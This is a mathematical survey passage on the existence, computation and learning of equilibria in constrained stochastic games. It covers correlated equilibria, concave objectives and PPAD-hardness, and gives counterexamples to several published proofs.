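In the original game, a player could also use a deviation that varies within a cell. But costs and transitions in the new game are constant on each cell, so only the average action probabilities over the cell matter. These averages may change from stage to stage, because the distribution of the state within the cell can change. Every deviation therefore has the same costs in the new game as one that depends only on the cell and the stage number, and the equilibrium withstands deviations of that kind.

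Instead of the Slater condition, this theorem requires only that each player can meet its limits whatever stationary strategies the others use, because the proof creates the necessary slack by raising every limit by ε/2. For example, the earlier game between a sender and a jammer has no stationary equilibrium when the limit on jammed transmissions is zero, but the equilibrium for a small limit ε is an ε-equilibrium of the zero-limit game. Its rate of jammed transmissions is ε, which is within the tolerance. Against the jammer's equilibrium strategy, the sender can meet the limit of zero only by staying silent, which is worse for it, and the jammer is indifferent.

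### Weak correlated equilibria

The limit of approximate equilibria is still useful if we keep track of the joint distribution of the players' actions. In the example with binary digits, the players always choose the same side. Over any interval of states, the frequency with which both choose left and the frequency with which both choose right each tend to ½. The limit is therefore a lottery that selects left for both players or right for both, each with probability ½. It gives them the same average reward of 1.5 as the original equilibria.

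This lottery is a weak correlated equilibrium, a concept that Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial introduced for one-shot games. Each player decides before the draw whether to accept the lottery. A player who accepts must take the action drawn for it. A player who refuses chooses its own action, while the others' actions still follow the lottery. Refusing is unprofitable in the example. The other player chooses left half the time, so a player who refuses and always chooses left earns only ½ · 2 = 1.

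Jaśkiewicz and Nowak prove that a constrained discounted game on a general state space has a stationary weak correlated equilibrium, in which the lottery over joint actions depends only on the current state. They take a sequence of ε-equilibria with ε tending to zero and pass to a limit of the joint action distributions. The limiting lottery satisfies every player's constraints exactly, and no player can gain from a deviation that satisfies that player's own constraints.

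This theorem requires slack of at least some fixed positive margin, whatever stationary strategies the other players use. In finite games, such a margin follows from the ordinary Slater condition by compactness. The same argument works for two players on a general state space, since each player's cost is continuous in the opponent's strategy. With three or more players, two opponents' strategies can oscillate together as in the example, so one has to assume the fixed margin separately. The margin again follows from the ordinary condition in ARAT games and in games with countably many states.

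In an ARAT game, the lottery is not needed. Each player can randomize independently, using its own action probabilities from the lottery. This leaves all costs unchanged and gives a stationary Nash equilibrium. If the available actions do not depend on the state, this is another proof of the theorem for constrained ARAT games.

### Total costs in absorbing games

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau later proved existence for games in which payoffs add up without discounting until play reaches an absorbing set of states. The usual method for games without constraints uses Bellman's equation and does not apply directly, because without discounting the equation may not map a bounded set of value functions into itself. The method of occupation measures works with and without constraints, but z(s, a) is now the expected number of stages spent in the state-action pair (s, a), which could be infinite.

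They therefore assume that the game is uniformly absorbing. This means that the expected time until absorption is bounded over all strategies, and that the part of it after stage k tends to zero uniformly over strategies as k grows. A bound on the expected time alone is not enough. Suppose a player can leave at once or choose a corridor m = 2, 3, 4, … With probability 1/m the player then spends m stages in the corridor, earning 1 − 1/m at each, and otherwise the game ends. The expected time in the corridor is one stage for every m, and all rewards are below 1. But the expected total reward is 1 − 1/m, which increases with m, so the player has no best choice. As m grows, almost all of the expected time moves to later and later stages, much as weight escaped to higher and higher states in the countable case.

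Discounted games are a special case of uniformly absorbing ones. If play ends after each stage with probability 1 − α, the expected number of stages after stage k is α^k/(1 − α), whatever the players do.

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau assume conditions that make the transitions and costs continuous in the players' strategies, rather than additivity. Their theorem also covers discounted games without constraints, so the game of Levy and McLennan must violate at least one of its assumptions.

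Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau proved in 2025 that, in a uniformly absorbing model with a general state space, one decision-maker and d bounded criteria, every strategy has the same expected totals as some stationary strategy that mixes at most d + 1 actions in each state. If the other players' stationary strategies are fixed in a game with bounded costs, player i has L + 1 criteria and so never needs to mix more than L + 2 actions in a state. The result does not simplify an equilibrium in the same way, because replacing player i's strategy with one that gives player i the same costs can change the other players' costs and best responses.

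## Shared constraints, correlated play and concave objectives

The strong Slater condition is often unrealistic when a player's limits depend mainly on the other players' behaviour. Many such limits are shared by all players, such as a cap on the total emissions of several countries. A player who deviates under a shared constraint must also keep the others within their limits, because the limits are the same.

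Sharing constraints between players can restore an equilibrium. The earlier game of Ni and colleagues has feasible profiles but no equilibrium. Both players want p(1 − q) to be large, but only player 1 has to keep pq at or above ½. If both players must satisfy both constraints, p = 1 and q = ½ is an equilibrium, because player 2 can no longer lower q.

More generally, if all players have the same objective and the same constraints, the best feasible stationary profile is an equilibrium. In a finite discounted game, such a profile exists whenever at least one profile is feasible, because the costs are continuous and the set of feasible profiles is compact. The argument does not require a Slater condition, and it also covers potential games, in which a single function measures every player's gain from deviating.

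### A shared constraint without a Nash equilibrium

When the players' objectives differ, sharing the constraints does not guarantee an equilibrium. Suppose two players each point in one of six directions, at 0°, 60°, …, 300°. Player 1's payoff is the sine of the angle from player 2's direction to its own, measured anticlockwise. Player 2's payoff is the negative of this, so each player wants to be somewhat ahead of the other. Their shared constraint is that the expected cosine of the angle between them must be at least ½. They can satisfy it by pointing the same way, since the cosine is then 1.

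The average of the directions in player i's mixed strategy is a point x_i in a regular hexagon. If the players randomise independently, the expected cosine is the scalar product x_1 · x_2, and the payoffs also depend only on x_1 and x_2.

In an equilibrium, x_1 would have to lie on the boundary of the hexagon. Otherwise player 1 could move it slightly at right angles to x_2, which leaves the expected cosine unchanged and raises player 1's payoff. The same is true of x_2. Every boundary point is at least √3/2 from the centre, so if player 1 copied player 2's strategy, the expected cosine would be at least ¾ and the payoff would be 0. Player 1 would then have room to move slightly ahead and get a positive payoff. Player 2 could do the same against player 1, so both equilibrium payoffs would be positive, which is impossible because they add to zero.

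So this game has no Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies. Since it has a single state, it is also a finite stochastic game without a stationary constrained equilibrium. The Slater condition fails because a player who chooses all six directions with equal probability makes the expected cosine zero, whatever the other player does.

### Constrained correlated equilibria

The players in this game can reach an equilibrium if a common random signal coordinates them. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and tells each player only its own recommended action. No player gains by departing from its recommendation. In the weak correlated equilibria described earlier, a player decides whether to accept the lottery before seeing the result.

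Ni and colleagues define constrained correlated equilibrium for games with finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of stages H. The distribution π of recommendations may depend on the stage and the current state. A modification φ_i is a rule by which player i replaces its recommended action with another, possibly at random. π is a constrained correlated equilibrium if it satisfies every player's constraints and no player can raise its expected payoff with a modification that satisfies its own constraints. Modifications may use the whole history, but as noted earlier, this makes them no more powerful.

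In the six-direction game, suppose the mediator chooses with equal probability among the twelve ordered pairs of directions that are 60° apart. The expected cosine is then exactly ½. Given a recommendation, a player knows that the other player's direction is equally likely to be 60° to either side. The average of those two directions is half the recommended one, so any modification that sometimes changes the recommendation would lower the expected cosine below ½. Since no player has another feasible choice, this distribution is a constrained correlated equilibrium.

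For shared constraints, Ni and colleagues replace the strong Slater condition with a weaker assumption. A player i's deterministic modifications are rules that never randomise, such as "if told to go left, go right". The assumption is that, for any feasible π at which some constraint is tight, some mixture of these modifications gives every one of them positive weight and satisfies the constraints, though not necessarily with slack.

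An example with two players and two actions each shows that this assumption is weaker. Every combination of actions must have probability at least ¼, so only the uniform distribution is feasible and no player can satisfy the constraints strictly. But if a player applies each of its four deterministic modifications with probability ¼, the distribution stays uniform, so the weaker assumption holds. The uniform distribution is also an equilibrium, since no player can deviate to another feasible distribution.

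### A map on joint occupation measures

The existence proof uses joint occupation measures, which give the probability of each state and combination of actions at every stage. If the players may correlate their actions, these measures form a compact convex set, as in the countable case, and so do the measures that satisfy the shared constraints.

The set of feasible joint measures is no longer convex if the players must randomise independently. In the earlier example of the room with two doors, the average of "both go left" and "both go right" is a shared coin toss, which independent players cannot produce. With shared constraints, the set of feasible joint measures can therefore serve as the convex domain of a fixed-point map only for correlated play.

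Let d be a feasible measure and π a distribution of recommendations computed from it. For each player i, a linear program finds the best feasible mixture of deterministic modifications. Let g_i be the resulting gain in player i's payoff, and let A_i be the set of joint measures that the best mixtures produce. Payoffs at each stage lie between 0 and 1, so g_i is at most H. Player i's part of the map consists of the measures

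(1 − g_i/2H) d + (g_i/2H) z, for z in A_i.

Player i's part of the map moves d towards the outcome of player i's best modification, going a larger fraction of the way when the gain is larger. If player i has nothing to gain, it leaves d unchanged. The full map assigns to d the union of all the players' parts, and the proof uses Kakutani's theorem to obtain a fixed point of this map.

That step has a gap because Ni and colleagues state Kakutani's theorem without requiring convex values, and they never show that the union is convex, which it generally isn't. One counterexample is a one-stage prisoner's dilemma in which the shared constraints are never tight. Each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If both players cooperate, each could gain 0.4 by defecting. The map therefore gives two points, one that moves a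 fifth of the weight to "only player 1 defects" and one that moves it to "only player 2 defects", but their midpoint is not in the union.

A fixed point of the map need not be an equilibrium. Suppose that under d, player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects. Player 2 has nothing to gain by deviating, so player 2's part of the map contains d, which makes d a fixed point. But player 1 would gain 0.2 by defecting. The proof assumes that a fixed point belongs to every player's part, but membership in the union guarantees only that it belongs to at least one.

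In one-stage games, we can repair both faults by averaging the players' parts instead of taking their union, which makes the values convex. At a fixed point, the changes g_i(z_i − d) that the players would make add up to zero. If recommendations change at random times, with player i's modification applied to its own recommendation at a rate proportional to g_i, then the fixed-point equation makes d stationary. Because each player's recommendation changes independently of the others, d must also be stationary when only one player's recommendation changes. That player's modification then leaves d unchanged, so it brings no gain. Hence all the g_i are zero and d is an equilibrium.

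But a second gap remains, because the weaker assumption does not make the best modifications upper semicontinuous. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, under the shared constraint that they match with probability at least ½. If they randomise independently and show heads with probabilities x_1 and x_2, the constraint becomes (x_1 − ½)(x_2 − ½) ≥ 0. Player 1's payoff is the probability that it shows tails. If x_2 is slightly above ½, its best choice is x_1 = ½. If x_2 is exactly ½, the constraint no longer restricts player 1, who can show tails with probability 1. The best payoff jumps from ½ to 1 in the limit.

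This game satisfies the weaker assumption. When the constraint is tight and the other player shows one side more often, always choosing that side meets the constraint with slack. When it is tight and the other player shows both sides equally often, every modification keeps the probability of a match at ½. In the second case, the continuity proof removes the constraint from the limiting linear program because it has no effect there. But the constraint still has an effect in the programs that approach the limit, as in the earlier problem with θz ≤ 0.

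The example shows that the proof of the existence theorem is incomplete, not that the theorem is false. Under the strong Slater condition, the result of Altman and Shwartz already gives a constrained Nash equilibrium for discounted and average costs, and every such equilibrium is also a constrained correlated equilibrium.

### Constraints that are concave for each player

In *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) look for Nash equilibria under shared constraints, without a mediator. They study one-shot games in which each player i chooses a point x_i from a compact convex set X_i. The constraints have the form c_j(x) ≥ α_j, where α_j is a threshold, not the discount factor. Each payoff and each c_j is concave in any one player's choice when the others' choices are fixed. A player's feasible replies then form a convex set, but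 the set of all feasible profiles may not be convex. For example, c(x) = x_1x_2 is linear in each variable but not concave in both together.

They also assume that, at every feasible profile, each player has a direction of change that raises all the tight constraints at once. This excludes the matching game above, since at x_1 = x_2 = ½ neither player can change the probability of a match alone. It does allow cases where a player has no feasible reply. In one of their examples, two players choose numbers between 0 and 1, and (x_1 − ½)(x_2 − ½) must lie between 1/111 and 1/11. The feasible profiles form two separate curved regions, and player 2 has no feasible choice if player 1 chooses ½.

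Under these assumptions, their theorem states that a constrained Nash equilibrium exists whenever some profile is feasible. The proof has three main steps:

1. Subtract ε|x_i|² from each player's payoff, so that every player has exactly one best reply.
2. Let the players reply one after another instead of all at once, because simultaneous replies could violate a constraint together. This gives a continuous map from each connected piece of the feasible region to itself. If the piece is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point within itself, the map has a fixed point. At a fixed point, no player wants to move.
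3. Let ε tend to zero and take a limit of these equilibria.

The second step uses a fixed-point theorem that goes back to Samuel Eilenberg and Deane Montgomery in 1946 and Edward Begle in 1950. Without contractibility, a continuous map need not have a fixed point. For example, rotating a ring by a quarter turn moves every point.

But the theorem is false as stated, because the six-direction game satisfies its assumptions and has no equilibrium. We can take the hexagon as each player's strategy set. The payoffs and the constraint x_1 · x_2 ≥ ½ are linear in each player's choice, and feasible profiles exist. At every feasible profile x_2 is nonzero, so player 1 can raise x_1 · x_2 by moving in the direction of x_2.

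The error is in the lemma that every connected piece of the feasible region is contractible. In the six-direction game, the players can point the same way and turn together through a full circle, so the feasible profiles contain a loop. Shrinking this loop to a point would require passing through a profile with x_1 = 0, which is not feasible, so the piece containing the loop is not contractible.

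To contract a region, Jordan and Kamgarpour move each player in turn to the centre of its feasible replies. They argue that only one point can remain after every player has moved, because each move removes that player's dimensions. But player 1's new position depends on player 2's old one, so the final positions can still vary. Suppose two players choose numbers between 0 and 1 that may differ by at most 0.1. Away from the ends of the interval, player 1 moves to x_2 and player 2 then stays where it is, so most of the diagonal x_1 = x_2 remains. The region is convex and therefore contractible, but their construction does not contract it.

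A natural correction is to require that the direction of improvement not lead out of X_i. The six-direction game does not meet this requirement when x_1 is a corner of the hexagon and x_2 is half of that corner, since player 1 cannot move further out. But with the correction, the theorem covers no case that Debreu's does not. A small step in such a direction gives player i a reply that satisfies every constraint strictly. That reply stays feasible if the others change their choices slightly, so the set of others' profiles to which player i has a feasible reply is open. This set is also closed, and the others' strategy sets are connected, so it contains all their profiles. Each player therefore always has a strictly feasible reply, and Debreu's theorem applies.

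Jordan and Kamgarpour leave Markov games to future work, because payoffs and constraints in those games need not be concave in a player's strategy. Writing strategies as occupation measures does not help when the players jointly control a shared state, because each player's balance equations then depend on the others' strategies. The framework does fit average-cost games in which each player controls a separate aperiodic chain. Each player in such a game chooses an occupation measure from a fixed polytope, and all costs are linear in that measure. But one-state games are a special case, so the six-direction game rules out a general existence theorem for this class too if the only further assumption is that some profile is feasible.

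### Goals that are concave in the occupation measure

So far, every objective has been linear in a player's occupation measure. Some goals are nonlinear because they concern the overall pattern of behaviour. For example, a robot exploring a building can spread its time evenly by maximising the entropy −Σ z(s, a) log z(s, a). A player imitating an expert may want its measure to be close to the expert's.

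Gemp and colleagues define a convex Markov game as one in which each player maximises a continuous payoff U_i(z_i, u_−i) that is concave in the player's own occupation measure z_i, or equivalently minimises a convex cost. Players face no constraints on other costs. Ordinary discounted stochastic games are the case where U_i is linear in z_i.

When the payoff is linear in the occupation measure, a player who draws one of several strategies at random before the start does as well as with a single stationary strategy whose measure is the average of theirs. When the payoff is concave, the single strategy can be better. Suppose there is one state with two actions, and the player maximises the entropy of its occupation measure. Tossing a coin once and then always using the chosen action gives zero entropy whichever action is chosen, while tossing the coin at every stage gives log 2, or about 0.69.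 A classical theorem of Glicksberg implies that an equilibrium in lotteries over strategies exists, but Gemp and colleagues want one in which each player uses a single stationary strategy.

Fink's proof does not work here because concave objectives have no Bellman equation. A player's best responses still form a convex set of occupation measures, since they maximise a concave function over a polytope. The corresponding strategies may form a non-convex set, as in the earlier switching example, where they lay on a curve. But such a curve is contractible, because we can slide all its points along it to one end.

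If every state has positive weight, the same works for any set of best responses. Each strategy corresponds to exactly one measure, and the correspondence is continuous in both directions. We can therefore shrink the convex set of measures to a point along straight lines and translate every step back into strategies. Debreu's 1952 theorem, which Gemp and colleagues apply, needs only this weaker property:

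- each player's strategy set is a contractible polyhedron, here a product of sets of probability vectors;
- payoffs are continuous, and the best payoff a player can get varies continuously with the others' strategies;
- every set of best responses is contractible.

The second condition follows from Berge's theorem. Gemp and colleagues also give a version of the proof based on a 2023 theorem by Kosowsky.

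States with zero weight complicate the third condition. A strategy can prescribe anything in such a state, but the prescription jumps when we move the measure slightly towards one that visits the state. Gemp and colleagues infer from the upper semicontinuity of the map from measures to strategies that the set of strategies stays contractible, but upper semicontinuity is not sufficient in general. Perturbing the initial distribution, as in the earlier proof for finite games, avoids the problem.

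The earlier seven-step proof, which applies Kakutani's theorem to occupation measures, extends to concave payoffs without using contractible sets. The only change is that each player maximises a concave function over the same polytope instead of solving a linear program. The solutions still form a convex set, and Berge's theorem still gives the closed graph. The proof also allows constraints on discounted costs if the Slater condition holds, so a finite discounted game can combine concave objectives with constraints and still have a stationary equilibrium.

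### When no small change helps, no change helps

Barakat and colleagues do not use best-response sets. They apply Brouwer's theorem to the map described earlier, and at the resulting fixed point no player can raise its payoff to first order. Because a player's payoff is generally not concave in its action probabilities, they need a separate argument that larger changes to those probabilities don't raise it either.

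Fix the other players' strategies, and let player i consider a change from u_i to v_i, with occupation measures z and z′. A concave function lies below its tangent, so the gain is at most

Σ_(s,a) r(s, a) (z′(s, a) − z(s, a)),

where r(s, a) is the derivative of the payoff with respect to z(s, a). This is the gain in an ordinary Markov decision process with r as its reward. Barakat and colleagues call r a pseudo-reward, because it depends on the current strategies.

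In that decision process, let A(s, a) be the advantage of action a in state s, meaning how much player i would gain by taking a there once and then returning to u_i. The total gain from v_i is

Σ_s z′(s) Σ_a v_i(a | s) A(s, a) ≤ C Σ_s z(s) max_a A(s, a),

where C is the largest value of z′(s)/z(s) over all states. The last sum is the largest first-order gain available to player i. If it is zero, no change of strategy can raise the payoff, however large the change. Barakat and colleagues call this property gradient domination.

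The inequality is useful only if C is finite, which is why the initial distribution must give every state positive probability. Under this condition, z(s) ≥ (1 − α)η(s), so C is at most 1/((1 − α) min η(s)). With ten equally likely initial states and α = 0.9, the bound is 100. If z(s) = 0, changing the actions in s has no first-order effect, as in the earlier entry game with a single decision-maker.

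Brouwer's theorem also requires the map to be continuous, so the payoff's derivatives must be continuous. Entropy violates this condition because its derivative with respect to z(s, a), −log z(s, a) − 1, grows without bound as z(s, a) tends to zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of distance from an expert's behaviour, has the same problem. The proof therefore does not directly cover exploration and imitation, two of its main examples. One remedy is to replace z(s, a) with z(s, a) + δ in the payoff and let δ tend to zero. The equilibria of the smoothed games then have a limit that is an equilibrium of the original game. The approach of Gemp and colleagues needs only continuous payoffs, so it covers entropy without smoothing.

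Barakat and colleagues present their result for a wider class, general-utility Markov games, in which player i's payoff may depend on everyone's occupation measures and is concave in all of them jointly. A team of robots, for example, may want its average measure to match a target. But all players move through the same states, so

z_j(s, a_j) = z_i(s) u_j(a_j | s).

If the other players' strategies are fixed, their occupation measures are linear functions of z_i, so the payoff is a concave function of z_i alone, as in a convex Markov game. The wider class makes some goals easier to express, but the earlier existence proofs already apply to it.

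### Equilibria from every initial state

Barakat and colleagues also claim that every game in their class has a Markov perfect equilibrium, which is a single strategy profile that is an equilibrium from every initial state. They argue this by letting the initial distribution concentrate on one state s and taking a limit. The limit is an equilibrium from s, but it may be different for each s.

The argument gives one profile for all states only if the equilibria are the same for every positive initial distribution. This holds for linear payoffs, because the first-order conditions require each player to use only actions with the largest advantage in each state, and a different initial distribution changes only the positive weights z(s) that multiply these advantages. For concave payoffs, the pseudo-reward r depends on the occupation measure, which depends on η, so the advantages can change as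 well.

A one-player game shows that a Markov perfect equilibrium may not exist. From state 1, the player always moves to state 2. At each stage there, the player stays with probability p and otherwise leaves permanently. The payoff, −(z(2) − ½)², is concave and is highest when the player spends half the discounted time in state 2. Let α = 0.8.

| | Start in state 1 | Start in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
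| Weight on state 2 | 0.16/(1 − 0.8p) | 0.2/(1 − 0.8p) |
| Best p | 0.85 | 0.75 |

No single p is optimal from both starting states. With p = 0.75, a player who starts in state 1 spends only 0.4 of its discounted time in state 2. The pseudo-reward for state 2 is 0.2, so the player would gain by staying there longer. If the player starts in state 2, the pseudo-reward is zero and the player has no reason to change. The payoff has continuous derivatives and satisfies all the assumptions of Barakat and colleagues, so their claim, which holds for linear payoffs, does not hold for concave payoffs in general.

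## Computing the equilibria

The existence proof does not show how to find an equilibrium, because Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point but gives no procedure for reaching one. Testing a proposed profile takes only one linear program per player, but there are too many profiles to test them all. Suppose two players each have three actions in each of ten states, and we consider only action probabilities that are multiples of 0.1. Each player then has 66 possible distributions in each state, which makes 66^20 profiles, or more than 10^36.

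### Best responses that go in circles

The players could instead take turns, each solving its linear program against the other's current strategy. If neither wants to change, the profile is an equilibrium, but this may never happen. In the earlier game between a sender and a jammer, let the limit on jammed transmissions be 0.1. The sender chooses the largest transmission probability p that satisfies pq ≤ 0.1, where q is the jammer's jamming probability. The jammer chooses q to maximise q(p − ½).

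1. If the jammer never jams, the sender always transmits, so p = 1.
2. The jammer then always jams, so q = 1.
3. The sender cuts p to 0.1 to stay within its limit.
4. Jamming no longer pays, so the jammer returns to q = 0 and the cycle starts again.

The Slater condition holds here, and the game has the stationary equilibrium found earlier, p = ½ and q = 0.2, but the cycle never comes near it. Averaging over the cycle does not give the equilibrium either. The averages are p = 0.55 and q = 0.5, which would put the rate of jammed transmissions at 0.275, well above the limit.

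### How hard the problem is

Complexity theorists classify this kind of problem using PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution, such as finding an approximate fixed point of a continuous map. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class.

Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a finite one-shot game is PPAD-hard. A one-shot game is a stochastic game with a single state, so finding a stationary equilibrium of a discounted game is at least as hard. Etesami (2026), in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, recalls that the problem is also PPAD-hard when each player controls its own chain and knows all its transition probabilities. This too follows from the one-shot case, because each chain could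 have just one state. Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, cite two results from 2022 showing that the problem for stochastic games is PPAD-complete. The problem is therefore also in PPAD, so in this sense having many states makes it no harder.

Computing a stationary equilibrium remains hard even when a mediator coordinates the players. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the mediator draws everyone's actions, and each player must decide before the draw whether to follow it, as in the weak correlated equilibria described earlier. A linear program finds such an equilibrium in a one-shot game, but Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang proved that finding even an approximate stationary one in a discounted stochastic game is PPAD-hard. Their result holds even with two players, only one of whom acts in each state,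 and with the discount factor and required accuracy fixed as constants. When only one player acts in each state, the mediator's draw randomises only that player's action, so a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is a stationary Nash equilibrium.

The difficulty does not arise if the lottery may depend on the stage. In that case, we can cut the game off once the remaining stages have negligible weight, then work backwards from the last stage, solving a one-shot problem for each state and stage.

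These results are for games without limits, but they carry over to constrained games because a limit may be too loose to matter. Limits that do matter create a further problem for correlated equilibria, because the set of these equilibria may not be convex. Suppose the sender's limit on jammed transmissions is ½ and the jammer is indifferent between all its choices. In one equilibrium, the jammer never jams and the sender always transmits. In another, the jammer always jams and the sender transmits half the time. A fair coin toss between the two is not an equilibrium, because the sender would do better to ignore the coin and always transmit. Jamming would then hit exactly half its transmissions, which the limit allows.

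In 2023, Martino Bernasconi, Matteo Castiglioni and colleagues showed that computing constrained correlated equilibria of one-shot games is intractable in general. If the number of constraints or the number of actions is fixed, their algorithm takes polynomial time to find an approximate equilibrium that maximises a given linear objective. If no player's constraints depend on the other players' strategies, an exact equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time.

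### One player controls the transitions

A single linear program is enough to compute an equilibrium in some two-player zero-sum games. In *Constrained Markov games with transition probabilities controlled by a single player* (2007), Altman, Sarkar and Solan assume that only player 2's action b affects the next state. Player 1 pays player 2 the cost c(s, a, b), and player 2 must keep the discounted value of each cost d^k(s, b) within its limit V^k.

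If player 1 uses the stationary strategy u_1, player 2 chooses an occupation measure z_2 to maximise Σ c(s, u_1, b) z_2(s, b). Player 1's strategy appears in this objective but not in player 2's balance equations or limits. By linear programming duality, the maximum equals the smallest value of

(1 − α) Σ_s η(s) φ(s) + Σ_k λ_k V^k

over all numbers φ(s) and multipliers λ_k ≥ 0 that satisfy

φ(s) ≥ c(s, u_1, b) − Σ_k λ_k d^k(s, b) + α Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, b) φ(s′) for every s and b.

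Player 1 wants this value to be as small as possible, so it can choose u_1 at the same time as φ and λ. The averaged cost c(s, u_1, b) is linear in u_1, so the combined problem is still a linear program. Its solution contains player 1's optimal strategy, and the solution of its dual contains player 2's occupation measure. (The constraint as printed in the paper lacks the discount factors, although the derivation leading up to it has them.)

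The game is also equivalent to a matrix game whose rows and columns are stationary strategies without randomisation. With ten states and three actions per player, that matrix is 59,049 by 59,049, whereas the linear program has 40 unknowns plus one for each limit.

Player 1 can have limits too, provided they are linear in its action probabilities. Altman, Sarkar and Solan call these subscription constraints. For example, a customer might pay in advance for the right to use a service with a certain probability in each state, regardless of how often that state occurs.

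If player 2's limits also depend on player 1's actions, the program contains products of λ_k and u_1, so it is non-linear, and it may have a solution that is not an equilibrium. Suppose a jammer that jams with probability p pays p + q to a sender that transmits with probability q, and the sender must keep pq at or below 1/8. Whatever q is, the jammer pays least if it never jams, so the only equilibrium is p = 0 and q = 1, with a payment of 1. The program, however, minimizes the payment while accounting for the effect of p on the sender's limit. Its solution is p ≈ 0.35, which limits q to about 0.35 and reduces the payment to about 0.71. This is not an equilibrium, because with q fixed at 0.35 the jammer would pay less by not jamming.

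### Adding up the duality gaps

If the players' interests are not directly opposed, we can still combine their coupled linear programs into one optimisation problem, but it is no longer convex. Each player's program has a dual, and every feasible solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the player's cost. For player i in a discounted game, the dual unknowns are numbers φ_i(s) and multipliers λ_i^k ≥ 0 with

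φ_i(s) ≤ c_i^0(s, u_−i, a_i) + Σ_k λ_i^k c_i^k(s, u_−i, a_i) + α Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, u_−i, a_i) φ_i(s′) for every s and a_i.

Multiply each inequality by z_i(s, a_i) and add them all up. By the balance equations, the terms with φ_i reduce to (1 − α) Σ η(s) φ_i(s), and by the limits, each constrained cost C_i^k is at most V_i^k. The duality gap

G_i = C_i^0 + Σ_k λ_i^k V_i^k − (1 − α) Σ_s η(s) φ_i(s)

is therefore never negative. If it is zero, z_i is a best response, because no feasible measure can have a cost below the bound. Conversely, for every best response there is a dual solution that makes the gap zero.

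The equilibria can be found by minimising the sum of the gaps jointly over all players' measures and dual unknowns. The sum is zero only if every gap is zero, so the points with value zero are exactly the equilibria together with their dual solutions. The existence theorem guarantees that such a point exists.

Singh and Hemachandra wrote this program for games with a single controller and for average-cost games with separate chains. The argument also works for any finite discounted game if we keep both strategies and measures as unknowns and add the equations z_i(s, a_i) = z_i(s) u_i(a_i | s), but the constraints then contain more products of unknowns.

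The earlier game between two battery-powered transmitters shows why the problem is not convex. Player i earns x_i(1 − 4x_j) from a sending rate x_i between 0 and ⅓, and its best response earns the larger of ⅓(1 − 4x_j) and 0. With the best dual unknowns, the sum of the two players' gaps is zero at the equilibria (⅓, 0) and (0, ⅓), but 1/9 at their midpoint (1/6, 1/6).

A solver that only decreases the objective may stop at a point that is not a global minimum. A nonzero objective value shows when this has happened, because the value at an equilibrium is exactly zero. In the single-controller case, if the controlling player's limits do not depend on the other player's strategy, the constraints become linear and the objective quadratic. Singh and Hemachandra point to methods that find a global minimum of such a problem in finitely many steps, though the number of steps can be very large. If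 the players' interests are also opposed, their costs cancel in the sum, which removes the products of unknowns and leaves linear programs of the kind above.

### Learning when each player controls its own chain

In several learning methods for games with separate chains, players improve their occupation measures step by step, using the fixed polytopes and linear payoffs described earlier. In a typical application, households store solar energy and buy the rest of their electricity from the grid. A household's stored energy depends only on its own consumption and weather, but the price depends on everyone's demand. The methods below assume that players have no limits on other costs.

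Etesami proposed the first of these methods in 2024 for players who know their own transition probabilities. *Learning ϵ-Nash Equilibrium Stationary Policies in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2024), by Qin and Etesami, drops that assumption. Its players see only their own states, actions and payoffs. Each player uses a measure q_i(s, a, s′) that also includes the next state and so determines both a strategy and a set of transition probabilities. The player considers only measures whose transition probabilities are consistent with its observations so far.

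Play proceeds in episodes. Strategies stay fixed during an episode, which ends once every player has tried each of its state-action pairs at least once. Each player then uses its samples to estimate which direction will raise its payoff, moves its measure that way, and returns to the nearest feasible point. This update is a form of mirror descent, a family of gradient methods that can also use other notions of distance. Every state-action pair must have a weight of at least some small δ_i so that the player keeps exploring. The players' only communication is a signal that ends the episode.

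Qin and Etesami prove that, with probability as close to one as desired, the strategies converge to an ε-equilibrium. They do not give a rate. Besides separate chains, they assume that

- under every stationary strategy, each chain forgets its starting state at a uniform exponential rate;
- from each of its states, a player can reach every other state in one step with some action, with a probability bounded away from zero;
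- the game restricted to the exploring measures has a unique equilibrium q* that is variationally stable.

The last condition says that at every profile q other than q*,

Σ_i ⟨g_i(q_−i), q_i* − q_i⟩ > 0,

where g_i is the gradient of player i's payoff and the brackets denote the scalar product. In other words, moving towards q* raises the players' payoffs on balance.

This is a strong assumption when payoffs are linear. If a player had another best response to the others' part of q*, switching only that player to it would make the sum zero, which violates the condition. So each player has exactly one best response at q*, and a linear function with a unique maximum over a polytope attains it at a vertex. If δ_i is small, a vertex uses one action in each state and gives the other actions only the minimum weight. Nobody therefore randomises at a stable equilibrium, apart from the compulsory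 exploration. The method's guarantee does not cover games whose only equilibria require randomisation, or the game with two batteries, which has three equilibria.

In 2026, Etesami presented a version without episodes or signals. Each player updates its measure after every stage, using a single observation, but revises its estimate of the transition probabilities only when the number of visits to some state-action pair reaches a power of two. The feasible set therefore stays fixed most of the time. The analysis requires separate chains that mix at a uniform rate, so that each player visits all its own states in bounded expected time.

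Without any stability assumption, each player's average regret after T stages is of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. The regret is how much more the player would have earned with the best fixed stationary strategy that keeps exploring. The constants depend on the size of each player's own chain rather than the size of the joint state space, which has nearly ten million states for ten players with five states each.

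The constants can still be large. For chains with two states, two actions, a minimum weight of 0.05 and an expected time of three stages to visit both states, the theorem applies only after about 53 billion stages.

Low regret implies an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws one of the T profiles at random and everyone uses it from then on. Such an equilibrium may be far from a Nash equilibrium. In the battery game, a fair coin toss between (⅓, 0) and (0, ⅓) is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but if both players independently used the average rates, (1/6, 1/6), each would want to send more. If the game has a stable equilibrium and the steps shrink at a suitable speed, the strategies themselves converge to an ε-equilibrium, again without a convergence rate.

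### Potential games and coordinate ascent

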